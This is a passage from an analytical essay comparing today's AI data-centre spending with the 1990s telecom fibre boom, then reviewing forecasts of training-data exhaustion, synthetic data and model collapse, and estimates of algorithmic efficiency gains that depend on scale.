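|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 10 | 100% | 160 |
| Private data networks | 45 | 40% | 173 |
| Voice calls | 45 | 10% | 66 |
| Total | 100 | | 399 |

If internet traffic had doubled every 100 days, the same calculation would give a 2,500-fold increase in total demand. Companies that believed the claim could therefore expect a shortage even if capacity grew 500-fold.

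Some in the industry also argued that cheap capacity would create its own demand. Odlyzko found little sign of this on the transatlantic link of SWITCH, the Swiss academic network. SWITCH more than doubled the link's capacity in the summer of 2000 and doubled it again in November, but traffic kept growing at its usual rate of about 88% a year.

Global Crossing, which laid undersea cables, correctly assumed that traffic would double each year, but this did not protect it from the glut. Odlyzko, who advised on lawsuits after the crash, wrote in 2023 that the company's mistake was to think that rivals would struggle to obtain undersea fibre, cable-laying ships and permits. Many rivals obtained them, encouraged by the belief in much faster traffic growth. One of them, 360networks, spent $850 million on a transatlantic cable, which later sold for $18 million.

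The price of bandwidth fell by an average of 65% a year for two years, to about 12% of its starting level. Traffic that doubled annually would have quadrupled in that time, so a company that kept its share of the traffic would have lost about half its revenue (4 × 0.12 ≈ 0.5). Dreazen reported in 2002 that only 2.7% of the installed fibre was in use.

Customers took up much of the surplus when video streaming spread in the early 2010s, according to ComSoc Techblog. Odlyzko's impression is that a large part of the fibre never carried any traffic, because better fibre came on the market first. Some companies installed the better fibre in empty ducts left from the boom.

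### What AI companies are spending and earning

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks the capital spending, in billions of dollars, that four large technology companies plan for 2026. Some of this spending is for projects unrelated to AI.

| Company | Plan in January | Plan in July | Plan in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
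| Microsoft | over 140 (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | over 640 | 720–745 | 720–740 |

In the third quarter they spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft reduced its plan because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate that the largest cloud companies could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027. That would be about $163 billion more than the cash they generate.

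In September 2025, OpenAI enlarged Stargate, its data-centre programme with Oracle and SoftBank, to about $400 billion, and its executives described plans that would require at least $1 trillion. The company had also promised to pay Oracle an average of about $60 billion a year for computing, more than four times the $13 billion it expected to earn in 2025.

The promise to Oracle looks less extravagant now, because OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year by August 2026. In late September, Axios reported a figure near $70 billion in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, citing unnamed sources. If both figures measured the same thing, revenue would have risen by about 75% in under seven weeks, so they may not. Anthropic's annualised revenue was less than $9 billion in November 2025. By the end of July 2026 it was above $65 billion, according to one unnamed source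 in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*.

Anthropic underestimated its own growth. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that the company had planned capacity for tenfold growth a year. Revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter. At that rate, demand triples in a quarter, whereas the plan allowed for demand to reach 1.8 times its starting level. If Anthropic started the quarter with the right amount of capacity, demand at the end was about 1.7 times what it had planned for.

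Projecting that quarter's growth forward would repeat what telecom companies did with the growth of 1995–96. If Reuters' source is right, Anthropic's revenue grew at least sevenfold between November and July, or about 16-fold a year. This is still faster than the company planned, but only a fifth of the first-quarter rate.

### How far the comparison holds

Demand for AI is easier to measure than internet traffic was in 1998. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, revenue rose 103% at Google Cloud and 48% at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה* also reports that Google's models now process almost 32 billion tokens a minute, four times as many as a year earlier. Like internet traffic, the token count measures use but doesn't measure what anyone paid. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth*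 (2026) reports that the popular AI feature in Google's search engine has made search less profitable.

Cloud revenue is a better measure, but some of it comes from AI companies that are spending their investors' money. Onwurah (2026), in *Dot-Com lessons for the AI bubble*, notes that Microsoft has invested over $13 billion in OpenAI and also sells it computing. Anthropic buys capacity from a company that has the chipmaker Nvidia as a major investor. Onwurah, a British member of parliament, was an engineer at a telecom supplier that collapsed in the crash, and she remembers suppliers lending customers the money to buy their equipment. Customers' payments to OpenAI and Anthropic are less exposed to this problem, and they have grown several-fold in a year.

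City AM's *Why the AI boom can’t be compared to the dotcom bubble* (2026) uses figures from the venture capital firm Redpoint to argue that AI capacity is scarce. At the peak of the fibre boom, companies used less than 3% of the fibre they had built. Today, customers commit to more than 90% of new data-centre capacity before construction starts. The two percentages measure different things. Telecom companies installed spare fibres because they cost little. A commitment to rent a data centre is closer to the orders that Cerf described than to actual use. Microsoft's late deliveries and Anthropic's unexpected growth are stronger evidence that computing power is scarce.

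Technical progress could still remove the scarcity, as it did with fibre. A 100-fold gain in optics over four years is about 3.2× a year, close to the 3× a year that Bengio and colleagues estimate for algorithmic efficiency. Better algorithms and cheaper chips together would multiply the AI work done per dollar by about 4.5 each year, or about 400 over four years. The algorithmic estimate is for training, and efficiency in serving customers may improve at a different rate.

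*Svět zaplněný AI se může zhroutit stejně jako internetová bublina*, a Czech opinion piece in Lidovky.cz, gives an example in which the use of AI grows tenfold. If chips become five times as powerful and models need half as much computation for the same work, the number of chips required is 10 / (5 × 2) = 1 times the present number, so companies could meet the extra demand with as many chips as they already have.

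AI users have so far used up much of the savings by giving models longer and harder tasks, such as agent work, which takes far more energy than a simple text answer. Nothing on the early internet absorbed cheap capacity so quickly. This difference is probably the best reason to expect AI to avoid a glut as large as the one in fibre, but it will last only if customers keep finding longer tasks worth paying for.

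Falling prices could also make revenue grow more slowly than use, as they did for bandwidth. Google's token count quadrupled in a year when its cloud revenue doubled, which shows how far the two can diverge, although the figures cover different products and so don't give a price per token.

A surplus of AI chips would be shorter than a surplus of fibre but worse for the owners. Analysts expect AI chips to remain useful for three to five years, so an owner cannot wait a decade for customers. In fibre, capacity grew about 125 times as much as demand, a gap that would take seven years to close if demand doubled each year. Installed AI computing power grows about 2.3× a year. If companies kept building at that rate for one more year while demand stayed flat, and demand then doubled annually, the surplus would last about 14 months.

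The companies paying for AI data centres are also financially stronger than those that laid the fibre. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) contrasts today's profitable technology companies with the heavily indebted newcomers of the 1990s. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026. This is less than half the $515 billion that the four companies in Fitzgerald's count spent in the same period, even though the bond figure includes Oracle.

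Bonds are only part of what these companies owe. Lidovky.cz reports that Meta had agreed to almost $183 billion of lease payments that had yet to begin, and to another $238 billion under contracts it cannot cancel. Companies often lease data centres for 10 to 30 years, so they would have to replace the chips several times during a lease. Investors have become less patient. Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion in market value in one day in October after it reported slower advertising growth and maintained its spending plans.

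### The case for and against an overbuild

Critics of the spending compare it with the revenue it would need to generate. Onwurah puts that at more than $2.5 trillion a year by 2030, and in 2025 the consulting firm Bain estimated $2 trillion. To reach Onwurah's figure in four years, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic would have to grow 25-fold from about $100 billion a year, which means multiplying by about 2.2 each year.

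That is slower than its 4.7× growth in 2025, and other companies would earn part of the total. Supporters of the spending can therefore say that the plans allow for a considerable slowdown. But the growth would have to last four years, and a total of $2.5 trillion would be more than the six largest American technology companies together earned in 2024.

Supporters also point out that shortages of electricity and chips limit how much anyone can overbuild, whereas in the 1990s a company could cheaply add fibres to a cable. This argument is strong for the next year or two but weakens later, because shortages encourage manufacturers to expand, and companies that ordered at the height of a shortage may all receive their equipment at about the same time.

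AI companies seem unlikely to repeat the 250-fold error about demand, since they can see their own sales and Anthropic's main forecasting error so far was to underestimate it. They are more exposed to a failure like Global Crossing's. A data-centre owner could forecast the use of AI correctly and still fail because rivals had built too much or because better algorithms had reduced the computing that customers needed. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout* (2026) suggests the risk probably differs between layers of the industry. Cheap computing would hurt a company that borrowed to buy chips and rent them out, but it could help one that sells AI services on rented chips.

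### If demand for AI fell

The telecoms crash did not slow the growth of internet traffic much. US backbone traffic roughly doubled in both 2001 and 2002, because it could grow on fibre that companies had already installed. AI use could also keep growing after a crash, on infrastructure that companies had already installed.

Forecasts of AI capability are more vulnerable, because many assume that each new model will train on far more computing power than the last. Training compute has grown 5× a year, while its cost has grown 3.5× a year. If developers stopped increasing their spending, training compute would grow by only about 5 / 3.5 = 1.4× a year, assuming other trends stayed the same. After three years, the largest run would be about 40 times smaller than if the trend had continued, and capabilities that depend on scale would arrive later unless algorithms improved faster.

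A brief fall in spending would affect the forecasts much less. If developers halved their training budgets once and then returned to the old growth rate, they would be about five months behind the trend.

Developers with money left could also buy or rent chips cheaply after a crash, much as the 360networks cable sold for 2% of its original cost. Chips that had been used to serve customers would become available for training. This might support one or two larger training runs, but the chips would age within a few years, and the next increase in scale would again need new investment.

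Forecasters should also avoid treating demand and capability as independent. Customers are most likely to stop increasing their spending if new models disappoint them, and developers would then have less money to train better ones. Rising revenue gives developers more money for training, as it has since 2025. A forecast that assumes spending will grow therefore also assumes that models will keep improving enough for customers to pay for them.

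## Predictions that training data would run out

Higher spending eventually brings more chips and electricity, but does little to increase how much people write. In 2022, text therefore looked like a firmer limit on AI than chips or electricity. One widely cited forecast was that developers would use up the best text by about 2024.

### Why larger models need more text

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the results:

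L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. A larger model reduces only the middle term. Reducing the last term requires more text, so a developer with more computing power does best to increase both the model's size and the amount of text.

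Earlier research had recommended that a developer with ten times more compute make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times more text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and training text should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with about as much compute as Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a test made up of exam questions, compared with 60.0% for Gopher.

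The Chinchilla rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter made data look much scarcer. Under this rule, 10,000 times more compute requires 100 times more text, rather than the roughly ten times more implied by earlier advice.

At 20 tokens per parameter, training compute of 6 × N × D becomes 120 × N². For a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which Epoch AI's 2024 study considered feasible by 2030, this gives

N = √(2 × 10²⁹ / 120) ≈ 4 × 10¹³ parameters

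D = 20 × N ≈ 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens

That is 800 trillion tokens, over 50 times the largest training set known in 2024, which had about 15 trillion.

The ratio of 20 is not fixed. According to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), other researchers have confirmed that model size and data should grow together, but one group found that better text lowers the best ratio. Commercial developers often use a higher ratio, because a smaller model trained for longer costs less to run. For example, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 8B on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter. If the developer in the worked example used 200 tokens per parameter, the same compute would require about 2,600 trillion tokens.

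### The forecast of 2022 and its revision

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, compared the growth of training sets with the growth of the text available for them. They projected demand both by extending the historical trend, in which language datasets doubled about every 16 months, and by calculating how much data the compute-optimal rule would require for a forecast amount of training compute.

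To estimate supply, they separated ordinary web text from "high-quality" text, such as books, news, scientific papers, Wikipedia and filtered web pages. They multiplied the number of documents by the average length. For example, 170 million papers of 6,000 words each contain about a trillion words. They assumed that books, papers and code would make up 30–50% of a good training set, and scaled up their total for these sources to include the rest. They estimated that there were about 9 trillion words of high-quality text, growing 4–5% a year. The largest training set at the time had 2 trillion words.

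Both projections had high-quality text running out in 2024, and the paper described this as almost certain to happen before 2027 if trends continued. Lower-quality text would run out between 2030 and 2050.

The same group published a new version in 2024, with a much larger stock and later dates:

| | 2022 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Text good enough for training | 9 trillion words (about 11 trillion tokens) | 300 trillion tokens |
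| Range | 4.6–17 trillion words | 100–1,000 trillion tokens |
| Central date of exhaustion | 2024 | 2028 |

The new version gave an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the revision, explains why the estimates changed. Researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could train models better than curated collections, which increased the estimated stock of good text fivefold. They had also found that models can train on the same text several times, which added a factor of two to five. Together, these changes raise the earlier estimate of 11 trillion tokens to between 110 and 280 trillion, close to the new estimate.

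The 2022 paper mentioned better filtering as a possible source of error but did not include it in its projections. A stock about 27 times larger still postponed the expected date by only four years. If compute grows 4× a year, the compute-optimal amount of data doubles annually, so even large errors in estimating supply move the date by only a few years.

The 800 trillion tokens in the worked example are 2.7 times the central estimate of the stock, 300 trillion, though still within its range. With demand doubling every year, training runs would need 300 trillion tokens about 17 months before they needed 800 trillion. Developers would run out sooner if they trained on much more data to make models cheaper to run. Epoch AI calculated that they would exhaust the stock by 2027 if they used five times the compute-optimal ratio, and by 2025 if they used 100 times.

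Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging services each hold about a quadrillion tokens of private text. Adding both to the public web would delay the exhaustion of training data by only about a year and a half. Training on private messages would also be a serious breach of privacy, and no single developer could use all of the data because competing companies hold it.

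### Repeating text and using other media

The evidence for repeating training text comes from Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*. They trained about 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, limiting the amount of unique text and varying the number of complete passes through it. A model that made four passes through 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than an otherwise identical model that made a single pass through 178 billion.

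The value of repetition declines gradually. Muennighoff and colleagues describe it with the formula

D′ = U + U × R\* × (1 − e^(−R/R\*))

where U is the number of unique tokens, R the number of repetitions after the first pass and D′ the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful. They estimated the constant R\* at about 15, which gives these values:

| Passes through the text | Equivalent amount of fresh text |
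|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 × U |
| 4 | 3.7 × U |
| 16 | 10.5 × U |
| 40 | 14.9 × U |
| Unlimited | 16 × U |

Suppose a developer planning the 2030 run has 100 trillion tokens of good text. Eight passes over that text would use the planned compute and be worth about 660 trillion fresh tokens, or four-fifths of the 800 trillion required. But the experiments used at most 900 billion tokens, about a thousandth as many, so the formula may not hold at that scale. The formula also failed for some models trained for very many passes (44, for example), whose loss began to rise partway through training.

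Muennighoff and colleagues also tried replacing part of the text with Python code. This worked as well as having up to twice as much training data, even when they tested only ordinary language tasks.

A developer can also keep the dataset fixed and enlarge the model. Epoch AI estimates that the gains could be equivalent to using up to 100 times more compute before they level off. They level off because a larger N eventually makes the middle term of the loss formula negligible but leaves the data term unchanged.

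In theory, images and video could greatly increase the supply of training data. Epoch AI estimated that the internet held about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. At 22 tokens per image or second of video, that is 440 trillion tokens, almost as many as the 500 trillion in the indexed web. Publicly available audio would add perhaps 50 to 100 trillion more.

This material may or may not help a model reason or write. Some experiments found that training on a mixture of text and other media improved results, but there has been little research on how much learning carries over. These estimates are therefore a better guide to how much data developers could process than to how much they would gain from it.

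### Synthetic data and model collapse

A model can write new text in any quantity, but training on it can make later models worse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues demonstrated this in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), using a small language model with 125 million parameters. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that output and repeated the process.

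Each generation predicted the original articles worse than a model trained on the real text did. The output also deteriorated. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model trained on generated text wrote about a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires, and the fifth wrote about something "translated into more than 100" languages.

Shumailov and colleagues call this model collapse. It begins with the loss of rare material. If a fact appears on average once in a million sentences, a sample of a million sentences has a 37% chance of omitting it. A model trained only on a sample that omits the fact cannot learn it, and neither can later models trained on that model's output. Over many generations, the text becomes more uniform and errors accumulate.

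But Shumailov and colleagues discarded the original articles after the first generation. When they instead kept a random 10% of the articles for each new round of training, performance declined only slightly.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained successive generations of models, with 9 to 125 million parameters, on short children's stories. When each generation's output replaced the previous dataset, the loss increased. When they kept the original stories and added each generation's output, the loss stayed the same or fell. The larger dataset only partly explains this difference, because models trained on an equally large but entirely synthetic dataset still got worse, though more slowly.

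They also proved a similar result for a simple linear model. If new data replaces old, each generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit (1 + 1 + 1 + …). If data accumulates, each new batch is a smaller part of the whole, and the added errors shrink:

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … ≈ 1.64

The total error never exceeds 1.64 times the error of the first generation. Results for images were less clear. Models that generated faces still got worse as data accumulated, though much more slowly, and they lost details such as glasses.

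*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) disputes that mixing real and synthetic data is enough. It finds that performance generally suffers unless the synthetic share of the training data shrinks towards zero, and that larger models can suffer more when the synthetic data differs markedly from the real data. Part of the disagreement arises because one of its main experiments fixes the total amount of data, so every synthetic example replaces a real one. A developer who has run out of real text instead needs to know whether adding synthetic text is better than adding nothing.

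The two sides also define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean error that keeps growing with each generation, while *Strong Model Collapse* counts a lasting loss of quality. *Position* (2025) argues that keeping a constant share of real data is enough to prevent collapse but may not be necessary. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that some models can avoid collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero, but it also constructs cases where models collapse rapidly even though data accumulates. Model collapse is therefore a good reason to keep human text and label synthetic text, but it doesn't show that synthetic data is useless.

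Developers can also improve synthetic data by generating many answers and keeping only the good ones, or by giving the model more computing time to produce better text. Epoch AI roughly estimated how much compute the second method would need. If a model reasons step by step, using ten times as much compute per answer, its answers may be as good as those of a model trained with ten times the compute. Generating a whole training set this way would take about as much compute as the training itself, so the total would double. If compute grows 4× a year, that would be a delay of six months. Epoch AI left synthetic data out of its forecast because, at the time, nobody had demonstrated this for the main training of a leading model.

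### Training on tasks with checkable answers

The 2022 forecast treated data mainly as a stock of existing text, images and video. Reinforcement learning can produce training material without such a stock if a program can check the answers. Developers combine a task, tools for the model and the checking program into what they call a training environment. For example, an environment might contain faulty software and the tests that a repaired version must pass.

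Game-playing systems had already generated their own training data. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play at or above the level of human experts using only games against itself. For a related system, AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind used roughly 100 times more compute to simulate games than to train the model. Villalobos and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that synthetic data could make the supply "virtually infinite", but they did not know how useful or expensive it would be for language models. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 later made much of their progress in mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning on data they generated themselves.

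The method still depends on human text, because a model has to succeed occasionally before it can learn from success. If each attempt has a probability p of being right, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a task on each attempt, it has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. If the chance per attempt is 0.01%, that falls to 1%. Training on text gives the model its initial ability. Tasks that the model almost never solves are of little use for further training, and tasks that it always solves are no longer useful, so developers need a steady supply of harder ones as models improve.

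Few figures for spending on environments are public, and the known totals for AI investment do not separate it from other costs. But the pauses of summer 2026 affected OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run, which suggests that environments have become part of developers' most important training.

In its summary of the 2024 forecast, Epoch AI wrote that leading developers spent far more on computing power than on data, and that it would expect the reverse if data became a bottleneck. Nothing public suggests that this has happened, and no known spending on data comes close to the investment in data centres. But the comparison is now less informative because developers use chips to generate training data in reinforcement learning, so a shortage of data could lead to higher spending on computing power.

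### How the forecast turned out

Villalobos and colleagues were largely right about demand for training data. In 2024, the year they had predicted, Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words. This was more than their central estimate of all high-quality text, though within its range. But they greatly underestimated the supply of useful web text.

The forecasters also overestimated how much a shortage would matter. But the 2022 paper said only that progress "might" slow and listed several reasons it might not, and by 2024 they thought developers would probably overcome the limit. Much of the later progress came from a kind of training that uses little new human text, so the size of the text supply became less useful for predicting how fast models would improve.

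The 2024 forecast has not yet been resolved. If the largest run of August 2026 was on trend, it used about 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That run would need about 50 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, a sixth of the estimated stock, or 160 trillion at 200 tokens per parameter, just over half. Neither figure implies that developers have run out of data.

Some researchers still expect data to be the main constraint on AI progress. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) argues that computing power grows exponentially while the amount of web text grows roughly linearly. This makes a shortage of new text likely in the long run, but the shortage would limit AI progress only if other kinds of training could not make up for it. The case is stronger in fields where good material is already scarce, and the paper mentions medical text and languages other than English.

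### Skills without cheap checks

Reinforcement learning works best where results are quick and easy to check, so skills that are hard to check may face a data limit of their own. A program can test a piece of software in seconds, and a developer could run a million such tests in a day. Finding out whether a business strategy worked may take a company a year, and a developer could not obtain a million comparable results however much it spent.

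Epoch AI suggests that AI models could do much of the checking. Reviewing a research paper is often easier than writing one, and judging a story is easier than inventing it. Models already evaluate some kinds of work about as well as people do. If models can do this checking, developers could use computing power to produce training data for many fields that have no exact test.

The weakness of this approach is that small errors in judgement matter most on difficult tasks. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are right, and a judge accepts all of them along with 5% of the wrong ones. Only about 17% of the accepted answers will be right. If half of the original answers were right, 95% of those the same judge accepted would be right. The judge would have to accept no more than about one in 1,000 of the wrong answers to reach even 91% on the harder task. More computing power produces more accepted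 answers, but doesn't improve the proportion that are right.

Skills learned on checkable tasks might also carry over to other work, so that developers would need much less data for each new field. The evidence from OpenAI's Astra is mixed: it improved greatly on games with definite winning states but hardly at all on one life-science test. Results from one model can't settle the question, and the difference might be due to training or test design.

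Villalobos and colleagues expect that models will eventually have to learn from the real world, for example from experiments, to surpass human knowledge of it. The supply of experimental data would depend on how many experiments laboratories can run and how long each takes. More computing power could help choose better experiments, but it would not make a cell culture grow faster or a clinical trial end sooner.

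## Algorithmic progress when computing power grows more slowly

When text looked scarce, developers found ways for models to learn more from the text they had. Many forecasters similarly expect better algorithms to make up for slower growth in computing power. The calculation in *From AGI to ASI*, for example, triples effective compute each year to account for better algorithms, regardless of investment in chips. Recent research casts doubt on this assumption, because many of the measured gains from better algorithms may have appeared only as developers trained larger models.

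### How researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency

Researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency indirectly, by comparing models from different years and inferring how much less training compute the newer ones needed to get the same result. Their estimates differ widely, partly because researchers compare different kinds of results.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, studied 231 models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well they predicted text in standard test collections. They started from the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues and replaced the number of parameters N and training tokens D with "effective" quantities that grow every year:

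N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y₀))

Here Y is the year a model appeared, Y₀ is a reference year, and the data determine a and b. A newer model counts as if it were larger and had trained on more text. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so the growth rates of effective size and effective data add. If each doubled every 16.8 months, effective compute would double every 8.4 months, which was the paper's estimate. That is 2.7× a year, which later authors usually round to 3×. The estimate covers only pre-training, the initial training on text.

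In December 2025, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into one measure of capability. They assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of more compute and b the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models of the same generation differ in compute but share a training method. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. But the result depends heavily on k, and the three Llama generations taken separately gave 5×, 4× and 20×.

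A third estimate concerns catch-up, meaning how quickly developers can match an existing model with less compute. It comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which Aaron Scher wrote for the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. For each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, Scher recorded the least compute that any model had needed to reach it. The compute required fell 16× a year at the median score. An average that gave more weight to scores with better data was 57×, which Scher rounds to 60×.

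| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Compute to predict text equally well | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Compute to reach the same capability, based on frontier models | 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI | Least compute to match an existing score | 16–57× | 2× to 30,000× at individual score levels |

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, can make catch-up much faster than progress at the frontier. An early example, DistilBERT, retained 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. But distillation requires a stronger model to copy, so a forecast of the most capable models shouldn't use the catch-up rate. That rate may suit a forecast of how soon others can reproduce those models.

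The catch-up estimate is also noisy. GPT-5 matched xAI's Grok 4 about a month later with roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, over a year. A reader commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* added that newer models are more likely to have trained for the tests, and that reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use. Scher expected 20× for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would lie between 2× and 200×.

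The 2024 estimate's range is also misleadingly narrow. It matches the 2–6× a year in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but the estimate assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites an argument by the economist Parker Whitfill that progress could be up to nine times slower without this assumption. The essay, by a researcher who also worked on the 2024 estimate, gives a personal guess of 10× a year for all stages of training, with an 80% range of 2–50×.

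### Gains that depend on scale

Forecasters who extend a trend in algorithmic progress usually assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in training runs of every size. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training models with older methods and comparing them with current ones.

They wanted to explain the roughly 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 estimate implied for 2012 to 2023. They started with a small Transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, and replaced modern components with older ones. These included the activation function (which transforms signals inside the network), the method for recording word order, and the optimiser (which adjusts the network's parameters). They also varied the normalisation, which keeps signals within a stable range, and the schedule for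 changing the size of the optimiser's adjustments.

Most of these changes improved efficiency less than twofold. Together with the switch to Transformers from the LSTM, an older type of network, they improved it 7.9-fold, although multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7. Published estimates for other advances raised the total to about 76:

- Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, added a factor of 2.
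- Better training data added up to 3.
- Better ways of dividing text into tokens added about 1.6.

A factor of 290 remained unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and found that Transformers benefited more from additional compute. After they subtracted the loss that no model can avoid, the rest fell in proportion to C^(−0.067) for LSTMs and C^(−0.093) for Transformers, where C is training compute. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067). The Transformer's advantage therefore grows as

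C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39

Every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. In the experiments, the advantage rose from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the models improved. By contrast, as compute increased, Transformers with the newer components improved at nearly the same rate as those without them.

The other scale-dependent change was the rule of Hoffmann and colleagues for balancing model size and training data. The older rule worked well for the small models on which researchers had tested it but wasted more compute on larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues extended these results to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for typical training runs in 2023:

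| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352× |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7× |
| Changes that do not depend on scale | 2.6× |
| Total | 3,360× |

The first two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 2024 estimate, and the difference could come from better data or from advances that nobody tested.

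Measured efficiency can keep rising even if researchers invent nothing new. Suppose a developer trains mixture-of-experts Transformers with more compute every year but never changes the method. Their efficiency would appear to grow about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but would stay at twice that of ordinary Transformers. If the logarithmic growth rate of compute halved, the 63% would fall to 28% (√1.63 ≈ 1.28), and if compute stopped growing, it would fall to zero.

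Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates how much slower past progress would have been with constant compute. It uses figures from an earlier version of the paper, in which efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025. With training runs fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain would have been 155-fold, with efficiency doubling about every 13 months rather than every seven. Nearly all of that gain came from adopting Transformers, which developers can do only once.

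*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only up to a limit set by training compute. Once a developer reaches the limit, further algorithmic improvements don't raise capability until it does a larger training run.

### How strong the evidence is

The experiments were small, with LSTM runs using less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so estimating the gains at 2023 scales meant extrapolating over about five orders of magnitude. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% up or down, keeping the curves fixed to a measured result, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain in these tests, so that conclusion is more secure than any of the totals. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes a total gain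 of 6,930-fold from the earlier version of the Gundlach paper, about twice the revised figure.

Researchers have also put much less effort into tuning large LSTMs than large Transformers. With better settings, LSTMs might scale better than they did in the experiments, which would reduce the Transformer's advantage.

On the other hand, the paper may have underestimated how much other methods depend on scale. It treats mixture-of-experts models as a constant twofold gain, but Forethought cites two other papers in which the gain grows with compute, reaching about sevenfold at 10²² FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP in the other.

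The essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* attributes much of the progress to better data, on which developers had spent billions of dollars. It points out that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependent methods alone can't explain. Gundlach and colleagues did not test different datasets, and their study covers methods only up to 2023, before reasoning models. If better data works equally well in small and large training runs, slower growth in compute would hinder algorithmic progress less.

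*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also finds that frontier progress has depended mainly on compute. Over the period it covers, frontier training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold, while methods shared across the industry improved efficiency only 7.5-fold. Yet the compute needed for more modest capabilities fell by a factor of up to 8,000. Slower compute growth could therefore delay the most capable models while smaller ones kept improving quickly.

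Developers might also respond to a slowdown by looking for different kinds of improvements. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that they may have found methods that favour large runs because they were scaling up. With constant compute, they would have more reason to look for methods that work at their existing scale. But good ones might be hard to find. Researchers at the University of Chicago's XLab found in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test.

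### A model of a compute slowdown

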